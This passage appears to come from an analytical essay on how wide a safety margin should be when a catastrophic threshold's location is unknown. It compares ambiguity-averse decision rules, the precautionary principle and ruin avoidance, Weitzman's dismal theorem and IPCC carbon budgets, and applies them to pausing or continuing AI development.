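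A planner's choice can also depend on options the planner doesn't take. Suppose D is 90 and the planner can choose only between staying at 0 and going to 10. Staying has a worst regret of 10 and going has a worst regret of 90, so the planner stays. If the planner could also choose any later stop, the worst regret from staying would rise to 100, because the best choice in hindsight might have been to go much further. The worst regret from going to 10 would still be 90, so the planner would go to 10.

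Critics regard this as irrational, since the later stops are no better than 10 and don't make 10 safer. Defenders can reply that people reasonably judge a choice by what else they could have done. That may describe hindsight fairly, but it is awkward for a public safety limit, because a company could make a higher limit look better simply by proposing still more ambitious projects.

### A set of priors

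In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a decision rule between expected value and maximin. They dropped the sure-thing principle and added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much, because the mixture is a hedge. They proved that anyone who meets their axioms acts as if they held a set of priors, calculated each option's expected value under the prior least favourable to it, and chose the option with the highest result.

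The rule explains both popular choices in Ellsberg's experiment. If the set includes every possible mixture of black and yellow balls, the lowest chance of winning is one in three for red and zero for black. In the other pair, it is two in three for "black or yellow" and one in three for "red or yellow". The rule reduces to expected value when the set contains only one prior, and to maximin when it contains every possible prior.

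Consider a planner who mostly trusts the even prior but gives a small weight, e, to any prior at all. For a planner who is deciding whether to move, the least favourable prior puts all of that weight on a threshold just ahead. A plan to stop at Q is then worth:

(1 − e) × V(Q) − e × D

Here V(Q) is the plan's expected value under the even prior. The second term is the same for a short journey as for a long one, so it can make setting out a bad choice but doesn't change which stop is best. The best stop is still 100 − D, where V is (100 − D)²/200, and setting out is worthwhile only if e is less than V/(V + D).

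With D at 60, V is 8 and the planner should set out if e is below about 12%. With D at 90, V is only half a step, so e must be below about 0.6%. The planner should go to 10 if e is slightly below that limit and stay at 0 if it is slightly above. This kind of ambiguity gives a yes-or-no answer because all the extra danger is in the first step and is gone once the planner has taken that step safely. A planner who believed the threshold lay just ahead with probability e would make the same choice.

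This holds only if the planner commits to a stop in advance. Suppose that D is 60 and e is 5%, and the planner sets out for 40 but reconsiders along the way. At each point, the least favourable prior now puts the doubtful weight on the next step. By 15, that weight has grown to about 6%, because safe progress has ruled out part of the even prior but has not counted against a threshold just ahead. Continuing is no longer worth the risk, so the planner stops there, 25 steps short of the original plan.

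A planner who foresees these second thoughts would stop before 15, because the last few steps to 15 are not worth the entrance fee on their own. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier step, so the planner never sets out. The same beliefs therefore lead the planner to 40 with a binding commitment, to 15 if the second thoughts are unexpected, and to 0 if they are foreseen. Heal and Millner note that planners using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoid such conflicts only if their set of priors meets a technical condition called rectangularity, which the set in this example does not meet.

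Ambiguity can widen the margin when it affects later steps as well as the first. Suppose the planner accepts an even prior but thinks the top of the scale could be anywhere from 80 to 120. The least favourable prior ends at 80, because it spreads the same total probability over a shorter distance. With D at 60, the planner commits to stopping at 20 instead of 40. Under minimax regret, the same ambiguity narrows the margin. The largest possible missed gain is now 120, so the earliest stop moves from 40 to 60.

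### The smooth model

Gilboa and Schmeidler's planner considers only the least favourable prior, even if it seems much less plausible than the others. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule. The planner gives each prior a weight, μ, according to how plausible it seems, and works out the expected value, EU, of an option under each. For two priors, the planner then chooses the option with the highest value of:

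μ₁ × φ(EU₁) + μ₂ × φ(EU₂)

The function φ determines how much the planner dislikes ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the planner is neutral to ambiguity and averages the priors. If φ rises less and less steeply, an expected value below a given level under one prior hurts more than one equally far above it under another prior helps. The economist Rick van der Ploeg (2017) notes that infinite ambiguity aversion leads to a maximin policy that does not depend on the weights.

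Suppose that tops of 80 and 120 are equally plausible and D is 60. An ambiguity-neutral planner stops at 36. An ambiguity-averse planner with φ(v) = −exp(−v/10), which is fairly strong aversion in this example, stops at about 29. There, the pessimistic prior has about 2.4 times as much influence on the next step as the optimistic one. As the aversion grows without limit, the stop approaches 20.

For a planner who fears only a threshold just ahead, the smooth model again leaves the best stopping point at 100 − D, but it makes the planner much less willing to start. With the same φ and D = 60, the planner should start only if e is below about 0.14%, compared with 12% for a neutral planner.

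The table shows where a planner starting from 0 should stop under each rule. The planner commits to a stopping point in advance and keeps any gains made before crossing the threshold.

| Rule | D = 30 | D = 60 | D = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even prior from 0 to 100 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret, top at 100, earliest stop | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Minimax regret, top may be 120, earliest stop | 90 | 60 | 30 |
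| Least favourable prior, e = 5% | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| Least favourable prior, top from 80 to 120 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Smooth model, top at 80 or 120 | 56 | 29 | 4 |

### Whether one prior is enough

Defenders of Savage object that Gilboa and Schmeidler build caution into their axioms, whereas his axioms leave people free to like or dislike risk. Heal and Millner reply that economists who use Savage's theory to give advice also assume caution, but do so later, when they choose how to value outcomes. This seems a fair answer, since both approaches require a judgement about how cautious to be, and it is hard to see why making it at one stage is more rational than at another.

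A more serious objection is that people who want to be consistent must state a probability even when they find it difficult. Heal and Millner accept that this requirement is defensible. But when the future of humanity is at stake and many untested models disagree, they call it "at best bold, and at worst dishonest" to act as if people know things they don't. They compare Savage's theory to Euclid's geometry, which is accurate enough over short distances but not across the curved surface of a planet.

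That is a good reason to distrust a precise prior for the AI threshold, but choosing a set of priors takes judgement too. With D at 90, a planner should set out if e is 0.5% but not if it is 0.7%, and nobody has evidence about AI that could separate those two figures. The smooth model requires even more judgements, since the planner must choose the priors, their weights and the strength of the aversion. Millner and colleagues take their main value for that strength from a study based on experiments with simple lotteries, and they admit that it is not definitive. People's attitudes to lotteries with unknown odds are weak evidence of how cautious a government should be about human extinction.

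In Truman Bewley's approach, the planner prefers one option to another only if it is better under every prior in the set, and otherwise keeps to the status quo. Heal and Millner find this too conservative, because the planner can reject a policy that is better under 999 of 1,000 plausible priors if it is not better under the last one. For AI, it is also unclear what the status quo is. Disagreement between the priors favours a halt if the status quo is the present level of capability, but favours carrying on if it is the present rate of progress.

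### Calibrated climate models

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a climate policymaker who does not know what temperature would trigger a tipping point and learns about it as the world warms. In this model, possible tipping points lower optimal peak warming by up to 0.5 °C, even without ambiguity aversion.

In the working paper *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) use a prior much like the one in the 0-to-100 example. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27 °C of warming, so the hazard rate rises as the world warms without crossing it. They add this prior to DICE, a widely used model of the world economy and the climate. Without tipping points, warming peaks at 3.3 °C along the best path. If crossing the threshold would mean that doubling carbon dioxide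 eventually warms the world by 6 °C instead of 3 °C, the best peak is 2.8 °C, and the best carbon tax for 2015 rises from about $10 to $13.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Lemoine and Traeger then use a version of the smooth model to make the policymaker more averse to uncertainty about the threshold than to ordinary variation in temperature. On their scale, 2 is neutral, and they go up to 100, which they call extreme. For a tipping point of medium strength, extreme aversion raises the best carbon tax by 6% in 2015 and 12% in 2050. Across the whole range of aversion, the peak temperature changes by less than 0.2 °C. Their journal article *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016) also concludes that ambiguity aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount". An earlier version of the model, with four kinds of tipping point, gave a similar result. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment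 of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2011) found that the possibility of a tipping point affected the cost of carbon more than ambiguity about its location did.

These results are weaker evidence against a wide margin than they seem. The policymaker in the 2012 model has one prior for the threshold, not several competing ones, and greater ambiguity aversion only makes them dislike the gamble more. When Lemoine and Traeger change the prior itself, the effect is larger. Lowering the top of the range from 4.27 °C to 3 °C raises the 2015 tax to as much as $16.50 for the strongest tipping points and brings the peak down to just above 2.5 °C. Raising the top towards 9 °C moves the best policy back towards the one for a world without tipping points. As in the 0-to-100 example, the result depends heavily on how far away the threshold is assumed to be.

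Millner and colleagues do use competing priors. They take 20 published estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, treat them as equally plausible and apply the smooth model to fixed policies in DICE. Under the standard assumption that 5 °C of warming costs 6.5% of world output, limiting carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level is worth as much as a permanent rise in consumption of about 0.63% to someone neutral towards ambiguity. Very strong ambiguity aversion raises that only to 0.76%.

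When they instead assume that 5 °C of warming would reduce output by 25%, the policy becomes much more valuable, and its value depends heavily on ambiguity aversion. Both assumptions imply the same damage at 2.5 °C, so experience of moderate warming could not show which is correct. Millner and colleagues do not calculate the best policy or include a hidden threshold, so their figures cannot be converted into a safety margin. Their results do suggest that ambiguity aversion matters most when the worst outcomes are very severe, as people worried about AI believe they could be.

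Millner and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion favours whichever policy narrows the gap between the expected outcomes under different priors, which is not always the more cautious policy. Cutting emissions narrows the gap if it helps most under the most pessimistic priors, but otherwise ambiguity aversion can lead to smaller cuts. Jensen and Traeger's *Pricing an Unknown Climate* (2022) similarly finds that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on how climate uncertainty translates into uncertainty about welfare. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), from the publisher KeAi, describes a model in which ambiguity about the climate or the damage from warming leads to larger emission cuts, while ambiguity about the cost of those cuts leads to smaller ones. For AI, ambiguity about the threshold may favour stopping early, but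 ambiguity about the harm that a halt might do, for example by driving development into secret projects, favours continuing.

Ambiguity aversion can also have the opposite effect when the hazard rate is high. Lemoine and Traeger show that it makes people willing to pay more to reduce a small chance of crossing the threshold, but can make them willing to pay less to reduce a large one. If a catastrophe is likely anyway and expensive to prevent, a cautious person may prefer to save the money for afterward. That makes sense if crossing the threshold leaves a hotter but habitable planet, but not if it causes extinction.

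## Ruin avoidance and the precautionary principle

A planner who maximises expected value will accept some chance of extinction if the gain is large enough. People who give ruin special treatment reject that trade because, if extinction happens, nobody is left to enjoy the gain. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) applies this reasoning to genetically modified crops and calls on governments to limit them severely without waiting for evidence of harm.

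### The case against modified crops

The argument has five steps:

1. Some losses are permanent. A gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table, and an extinct species cannot recover.
2. Small risks of a permanent loss build up. If each exposure carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% risk taken 100 times leaves about a 37% chance of survival, and taken 500 times it leaves less than 1%.
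3. Nobody can therefore defend a small risk of ruin as a one-off, because the same defence would justify the next one.
4. If the harm is irreversible and spreads through the whole system, it lasts for ever. Taleb and colleagues treat such a loss as infinite, so no finite gain can outweigh any chance of it.
5. Anyone who proposes an action that might cause such a loss must first show with near-certainty that it is safe.

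Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harm that could spread everywhere. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and engineers have studied them for decades, so governments can weigh the costs and benefits of a modest number of reactors. Vaccines are exempt for the same reason. GM crops are different, they argue, because the plants cross with wild relatives and can't be removed once they spread. By 2014 nearly 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified, so an unforeseen defect could affect much of the food supply at once. Traditional breeders alter plants too, but slowly and in one place at a time, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads.

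A common objection is that nothing is completely safe, and that anyone who took the argument seriously would never cross a road. Taleb and colleagues convincingly answer that a pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else to die, which is why they limit the principle to harm that spreads.

Defenders of GM crops also point out that Europeans adopted potatoes and tomatoes from the Americas without an ecological disaster. Taleb and colleagues compare this to calling Russian roulette safe because the previous player survived. The comparison is fair for small risks but not for large ones. Suppose someone thinks a crop is equally likely to be harmless or to carry some yearly chance of disaster. If that chance is 1 in 6, ten safe years reduce the probability that the crop is dangerous from 50% to about 14%. If it is 1 in 10,000, ten safe years leave that probability at almost 50%.

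A third objection is that refusing the crops causes deaths. Golden rice, for example, contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, which many poor children lack. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody should play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and that vitamin supplements and better farm policy could meet the same need. This reply is weaker where those alternatives fail, such as in villages that supplements don't reach.

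The weakest part of Taleb and colleagues' argument is the claim that GM crops could cause ruin. They describe how a defect might spread, but they don't identify a specific way a crop would end human life. They think they don't need to, because analysts can judge how far harm would spread without knowing what the harm would be. But wide spread doesn't make something dangerous, since harmless things such as popular songs also spread around the world. When biologists object, Taleb and colleagues reply that a gambler who wants to understand roulette should ask a probabilist, not a carpenter. The probabilist still has to know whether ruin is a possible outcome, and for crops that is a question for biologists.

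### Repetition and a fixed threshold

The 37% figure assumes that every exposure is a new, independent gamble. That assumption fails for a fixed threshold that causes catastrophe as soon as someone crosses it, because every level already reached safely remains safe. On the 0-to-100 scale with an even prior, a planner who moves to 1 and stays there for a hundred years has a 99% chance of surviving.

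Taleb and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup on a table. The cup survives millions of small earthquakes because shocks below its breaking point do not add up, but one large shock would break it for good.

Each new level does add risk. A planner who moves from 0 to 50 one step at a time has a 50% chance of surviving, compared with 61% for fifty independent gambles that each carry a 1% risk of ruin. At 100, the planner's chance of survival is zero. For a fixed threshold, the ruin argument therefore applies to further progress and not to continued use of what people already have.

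It also gives a good reason to limit the total risk rather than the risk of each step. Suppose a regulator allows any step with no more than a 2% chance of crossing the threshold. The first step has a 1% chance, and the chance does not exceed 2% until the planner has reached 51, so the planner can take a 51% total risk of catastrophe while following the rule.

To limit total risk, a planner still has to choose a numerical limit and a prior over the threshold's location. The table shows how far a planner starting from 0 could go under two limits, using the four priors from the resource models, each with an average threshold of 50.

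| Prior for the threshold | Total risk of 1% | Total risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Between 40 and 60 | 40.2 | 42 |
| Constant hazard rate | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Falling hazard rate | 0.3 | 2.7 |

A 1% tolerance permits one step under the even prior, but just over 40 steps if the threshold is known to lie between 40 and 60. The principle that ruin is unacceptable specifies neither the tolerance nor the prior, so it cannot determine how wide the margin should be.

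A tolerance of zero would stop the planner at 0 in three of the four rows and at 40 in the other. In practice, Taleb and colleagues require near-certainty of safety rather than zero risk, and they count some natural risks as practically zero because life has survived them for three billion years. For nuclear power, they write that "direct analysis" should determine how small a quantity is acceptable. But an analyst who did not know where the danger began would still have the original problem of setting a limit without that knowledge.

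Taleb and colleagues are right, however, that ignorance is a reason for more caution under this rule. For any tolerated risk below 50%, a planner who thinks the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100 must stop earlier than one who knows it is between 40 and 60. A planner who maximises expected value may instead go further when they know less, if the loss from crossing the threshold is small enough.

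Repetition matters again if danger continues at every level, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If existing AI systems carried a constant 0.1% chance of catastrophe every month, humanity would have only about a 30% chance of surviving a century with them. Halting development would leave that monthly risk in place, so someone determined to avoid ruin would have to withdraw the systems or make them safer. If the risk instead halved each month, the total would never exceed 0.2%. The ruin argument therefore depends on whether people can reduce the danger over time.

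### The dismal theorem

Expected loss can be infinite even if no single outcome is infinitely bad. The economist Martin Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) shows how uncertainty about the structure of a problem makes extreme outcomes more likely than they first appear.

Suppose a scientist has ten readings from a bell curve and wants to know the chance that the next will be at least five standard deviations above the average. If the scientist knows the true average and spread, the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the scientist has to estimate both from the ten readings, it rises to about 1 in 2,000, because the true spread may be larger than the sample suggests. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Further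 readings make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

Weitzman combines the fat tail with the common economic assumption that each halving of people's income reduces their welfare by more than the last. As income approaches zero, the welfare loss grows without limit. If the loss grows fast enough relative to how quickly its probability falls, the expected loss is infinite.

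A simple lottery has the same property. It has a 1 in 2 chance of a loss of 1, a 1 in 4 chance of a loss of 2, a 1 in 8 chance of a loss of 4, and so on. Each possible loss adds one half to the average, so the average loss is infinite even though every possible loss is finite.

William Nordhaus, the economist who created the DICE climate model, accepted the theorem's mathematics but described it as holding only under "limited conditions" on the structure of uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk (Nordhaus 2010). The lottery shows how much such conditions matter. If the probability starts at 3 in 4 for a loss of 1 and is divided by four instead of two each time the loss doubles, the expected loss is only 1.5.

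Limiting the worst possible loss also makes the expected loss finite. In the original lottery, the expected loss is 6 if no loss can exceed about 1,000, and 11 if the limit is about a million. Extinction is plausibly such a limit, since people would have nothing more to lose, but setting the limit requires judging how bad extinction would be compared with ordinary losses.

Weitzman answered Nordhaus's criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them. That priority seems right, because very unlikely outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit calculation even if the expected loss is finite. An economist who leaves them out may recommend a safety margin that is far too narrow.

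### Comparing infinite losses

Treating extinction as a literally infinite loss does not justify any particular safety margin. A 1% chance of extinction then has the same infinite expected loss as a 50% chance, and halting AI development also carries some chance of extinction, for example from a war over enforcing the halt. A planner comparing expected losses therefore has no reason to prefer halting to racing ahead.

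The loss is also probably finite. Taleb and colleagues reason that extinction is permanent, but humanity would eventually have ended anyway. If other causes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each year, extinction today would shorten humanity's future by an average of a thousand years. That is an enormous loss, but a planner can still compare it with other losses.

A more workable version of ruin avoidance is to choose whatever gives humanity the best chance of survival and ignore all other benefits. Suppose a planner at 0 faces a 20% chance of extinction from causes other than AI. One step carries a 1% chance of crossing the AI threshold but reduces the other danger to 18%. The step raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81.2%, so the planner should take it. If the step reduced the other danger only to 19.5%, the chance of survival would fall to 79.7% and the planner should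 stay at 0. Few people would accept this rule as a complete guide to policy, because it gives no weight to curing diseases that threaten individuals but not humanity.

Taleb and colleagues would distrust the step in either case. They argue that using a new technology to fight an old danger tends to create further dangers, and that removing the cause of a threat is usually wiser than adding something. That advice is sensible for a benign growth, where surgery may do more harm than leaving it alone. It is less convincing when the old danger could itself cause ruin, and they list pandemics among the disasters that a closely connected world makes worse. But people who expect AI to prevent a catastrophe have no better record of past trials to draw on than people who expect it to cause one.

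### Versions of the precautionary principle

Governments have adopted a much weaker principle than Taleb's. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations agreement, governments may not use scientific doubt as an excuse for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment from threats of serious or irreversible damage. They could still refuse to act because a measure cost too much. A planner following Principle 15 could stop almost anywhere on the 0-to-100 scale, while Taleb's version would keep the planner at 0 until someone showed that the first step was safe.

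The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each one carries risks. A regulator who bans a drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This answers the drug example, but not a choice in which both options could lead to ruin.

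In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, based on John Rawls's account of when maximin is reasonable. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, describe Gardiner's paper as seminal and note that philosophers increasingly defend principles of this type for possible catastrophes. Gardiner would apply maximin only if four conditions hold:

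- The threat is realistic.
- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this debate accept that a threat must be realistic to justify precautions. This requirement rules out precautions against purely imaginary dangers, but it shifts much of the dispute to what counts as "realistic".

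Critics of Gardiner doubt that a single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions better, and that such practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. For a planner who does not know where the threshold is, this is a useful warning against treating the width of a margin as the only measure of caution. A captain in fog can also slow down, post a lookout or take soundings, but still has to decide how far to keep from the rocks.

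Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, has tried to answer Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportional to the threat. He defines proportionality as consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a precaution must not create a danger that the same version of the principle would forbid. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

Steel's answer to Sunstein provides two good tests for a proposed safety margin, consistency and efficiency, but no way to calculate one. Consistency would rule out an AI halt that created a realistic risk of nuclear war if the principle behind the halt forbade realistic risks of catastrophe. Efficiency would rule out a margin wider than necessary. Neither test determines how wide the margin must be when the threshold could be almost anywhere, because a planner who wants to guard against every possible location must halt at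 once, while one who ignores the less plausible locations can go further.

In a later article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls maximin a generally terrible rule for regulators, but thinks it may make sense when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. He remains cautious about using it if eliminating the danger would also eliminate very large gains. He also notes that a new technology may offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", which counts against focusing only on the worst case. Advanced AI could bring either a catastrophe or a miracle, so Sunstein's view does not clearly favour either a halt or further development.

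The reasons for focusing on the worst case also affect how long a precaution should last. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies ambiguity aversion as one reason and risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known, as another. Gardiner's principle applies only when the probabilities are unknown. If researchers somehow established that the next AI model had a 1% chance of causing extinction, his argument for maximin would no longer apply, but someone who refused to risk ruin would still reject the model.

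### Gardiner's conditions and AI

The danger of losing control of a superintelligent system probably meets the condition that a threat be realistic. The survey that Scher and colleagues cite contains only opinions, but so many AI researchers took an extremely bad outcome seriously that the threat is hard to dismiss as fantasy. It is much less clear that a catastrophe from a model only slightly stronger than today's best is realistic. Under maximin, the nearest realistic location for the threshold sets the limit, so someone who counts only superintelligence as a realistic danger can allow years of development.

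**No reliable probabilities.** This condition fits AI well, since experts' probability estimates are not based on a record of comparable cases. But most experts would agree that a large jump in capability is more dangerous than a small one. This helps them compare the risks of two steps, but does not give them a probability for either.

**Little concern for further gains.** AI fits this condition least well. A patient with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what the next generation of AI could discover, and so may people who hope it will end poverty. The condition also fails in the 0-to-100 example, because every step is assumed to be worth as much as the last.

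The condition is easier to meet if each further step brings smaller gains. Suppose the first 30 steps would bring most of the medicines and wealth that people want, and the other 70 would add only small improvements. Someone could then reasonably apply maximin at step 30 but not at step 0. On this view, the margin depends partly on where the threshold might be and partly on where further progress stops mattering much. The Future of Life Institute relies on a similar idea when it presents controllable AI tools as an alternative to superintelligence. Whether such tools can deliver most of the benefits is an open question about technology that Gardiner's principle cannot settle.

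Maximin requires the alternatives to the cautious option to have unacceptable possible outcomes. Continued development meets this condition if it could lead to extinction. But the cautious option must also have a better worst case. A halt that everyone obeyed would protect people from new AI systems, but one that drove development into secret military projects might end in the same loss of control. The planner would then need to estimate how likely each outcome is, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

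Gardiner's conditions therefore support an enforceable prohibition on superintelligence more strongly than an immediate halt, because at higher capability the danger is more realistic and, if the gains diminish, people give up less by stopping. The case for halting today depends on judging that the next models are realistically dangerous and that people can do without their benefits.

### Caution when nobody can observe past actions

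In most of these arguments, people choose precaution as a principle. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) shows how it can also arise because decision-makers have poor information about the past. The paper models a society whose activity, such as burning fossil fuels, adds to a stock. If the stock passes an unknown threshold, nobody notices, but a catastrophe that would end all further benefits becomes more likely from then on.

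A succession of decision-makers with the same goals chooses the level of activity, each for only a moment. If they can observe what their predecessors did, they can follow the best possible plan. If one of them adds more to the stock than planned, successors think it more likely that society has already crossed the threshold. They then become less restrained, because nothing they do can undo a crossing.

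That response is sensible if they have already passed the threshold, so the official counts it as a benefit of acting more boldly. When successors cannot observe the extra activity, the benefit disappears and the official acts more cautiously. Low activity makes everyone think the threshold is probably still ahead, which makes further caution seem worthwhile, so activity stays below the best level throughout. Guillouet and Martimort see this as a possible foundation for the precautionary principle, and their simulations suggest that the excess caution reduces social welfare only slightly.

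These results give limited support to a wide margin for AI. The excess caution goes beyond what an expected-value planner would choose, so the model shows only that more caution may sacrifice little, not that it is better. The decision-makers in the model also share the same goals, whereas AI companies compete. A company that hides a training run from its rivals may be trying to overtake them, and the model does not include that motive.

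The revised paper, *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), also leaves the unobserved-actions result out of its main text and concentrates on a single decision-maker. As time passes without a catastrophe, it becomes more likely that the threshold is still ahead, so there is more to protect and a stronger reason for caution. In one example, the decision-maker starts with a 90% belief that society has already crossed the threshold and sets activity at 1.85, close to the level of 2 that would be best if caution were useless. A decision-maker who knew the threshold was still ahead would start at 0.59. After about five years without a catastrophe, the initially pessimistic decision-maker becomes the more cautious of the two.

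A companion paper, *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), assumes that each new official ignores this evidence and starts with the same belief, however long society has survived. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe takes ten years on average to arrive, the chance that one was already on its way fell from 50% to 27% after ten safe years. Under the paper's assumption, a new official would still put it at 50%.

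If officials start out too pessimistic about still being on the safe side of the threshold, they tend to act too aggressively because they think there is less left to protect. A temporary cap on early activity then improves welfare if the furthest possible threshold is either close enough or distant enough. If officials are too optimistic, the same formula can instead imply a minimum level of activity. To apply this to AI, legislators would therefore need to know which way the decision-makers were biased before they could tell whether a cap would help.

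## Carbon budgets

Limiting the total chance of crossing a threshold requires a prior for its location. Climate scientists have worked out such a prior for global warming. A remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a chosen limit.

The method works because each tonne of CO2 causes nearly the same amount of warming, whenever and wherever someone emits it. As CO2 builds up in the air, each extra tonne traps less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb carbon and heat less effectively, and these two effects roughly cancel.

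### From degrees to tonnes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, set out the current method in 2021. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, apply it to newer measurements. For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, counted from the start of 2026, the calculation is this:

1. Human activity warmed the world by 1.24 °C on average over 2016–2025, compared with 1850–1900. That leaves 0.26 °C.
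2. Other emissions will add about 0.10 °C. This covers gases such as methane, and also the loss of sulphur pollution, which currently cools the planet. That leaves 0.16 °C for CO2.
3. The central estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt) of CO2 cause 0.45 °C of warming. Dividing 0.16 by 0.45 gives about 360 Gt.
4. The 1.24 °C is an average for the decade, so the 360 Gt runs from the middle of it. People emitted 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025. Feedbacks that the other terms leave out, such as carbon from thawing permafrost, take another 7 Gt.

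These rounded figures leave about 140 Gt, and the published budget is 130 Gt. At the 2025 rate of 42 Gt a year, people would use up the published budget in a little over three years.

The method also has a term for any warming that would follow after emissions stopped, which the central calculation sets at zero.

Warming is already so close to 1.5 °C that small errors in estimating it matter a great deal for the remaining carbon budget. If warming so far were 0.01 °C higher than estimated, the budget would be 22 Gt smaller, about half a year of emissions.

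### The price of better odds

The odds come from uncertainty in step 3 about how much warming a tonne causes. A more cautious budget assumes a higher figure. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, it assumes roughly 0.64 °C per 1,000 Gt instead of 0.45 °C, which reduces the budget to 30 Gt.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) gave carbon budgets, counted from the start of 2020, of 500 Gt of CO₂ for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, 400 Gt for a 67% chance and 300 Gt for an 83% chance. Moving from a 50% to an 83% chance reduces the budget by 200 Gt, or 40%. *What is left in the global carbon budget?*, a briefing by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, equates the 500 Gt budget to eleven years of emissions at the rate of the time and the 300 Gt budget to six years.

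| Limit and starting date | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance | Given up between 50% and 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C, from 2020 | 500 Gt | 400 Gt | 300 Gt | 40% |
| 1.5 °C, from 2026 | 130 Gt | 80 Gt | 30 Gt | 77% |
| 1.7 °C, from 2026 | 500 Gt | 390 Gt | 300 Gt | 40% |
| 2 °C, from 2020 | 1,350 Gt | 1,150 Gt | 900 Gt | 33% |
| 2 °C, from 2026 | 1,050 Gt | 860 Gt | 690 Gt | 34% |

After six years of emissions and revised estimates, the carbon budget once given for 1.5 °C is now the budget for 1.7 °C. Choosing better odds of staying within 1.5 °C now means giving up 77% of the remaining budget, up from 40%, although the amount given up has halved from 200 to 100 billion tonnes. The percentage has risen because emissions since the middle of the decade are subtracted from both the budget for lower odds and the budget for higher odds, and they use up a larger share of the second,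 which was smaller to begin with. A government that waits until the budget is nearly gone before choosing its odds will have to give up almost all of what remains to get good ones.

The budgets can also be read as a prior for the point at which emissions will have caused 1.5 °C of warming. In Forster and colleagues' figures, the probability that this point lies within the next 30 Gt is 17%, rising to 33% for 80 Gt, 50% for 130 Gt and 83% for 340 Gt. The hazard rate is fairly steady over this range. If emissions have not yet reached the point, each further year at the 2025 rate has roughly a one in five or one in six chance of reaching it.

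The stopping rule would also require knowing the damage from crossing the threshold and the gain from each tonne emitted. A carbon budget leaves both out, so someone has to choose a tolerable risk instead. An 83% chance of success means a 17% chance of failure, which seems high for anything resembling ruin. The 83% figure is a convention of IPCC reports, where it marks the edge of the range that scientists call "likely", and is not based on how bad failure would be.

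*Optimal Abatement Schedules for Excess Carbon Emissions Towards a Net-Zero Target*, a 2026 paper on how to use a carbon budget that fluctuates at random, finds that society should stop emitting before the budget runs out if it values the unused part highly enough.

### Revisions larger than the margin

The newest estimate, in the November 2026 edition of the Global Carbon Budget, an annual report by an international group of scientists, is 150 Gt from the start of 2027 for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, 510 Gt for 1.7 °C and 1,035 Gt for 2 °C, according to Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026). Fossil fuel emissions fell slightly in 2026, but total emissions, which include deforestation and peat fires, rose to a projected 43.3 Gt, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). At that rate, 150 Gt would last about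 three and a half years.

A year earlier, the Global Carbon Project, which produces the report, had put the 1.5 °C budget at 170 Gt. Its estimate then fell by only 20 Gt, although people emitted more than 43 Gt. Forster and colleagues' budget did not fall between their last two updates. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the team's estimate of human-caused warming rose less than expected, which largely offset another year of emissions. The two teams' estimates for January 2026 differ by 40 Gt, nearly a year's emissions.

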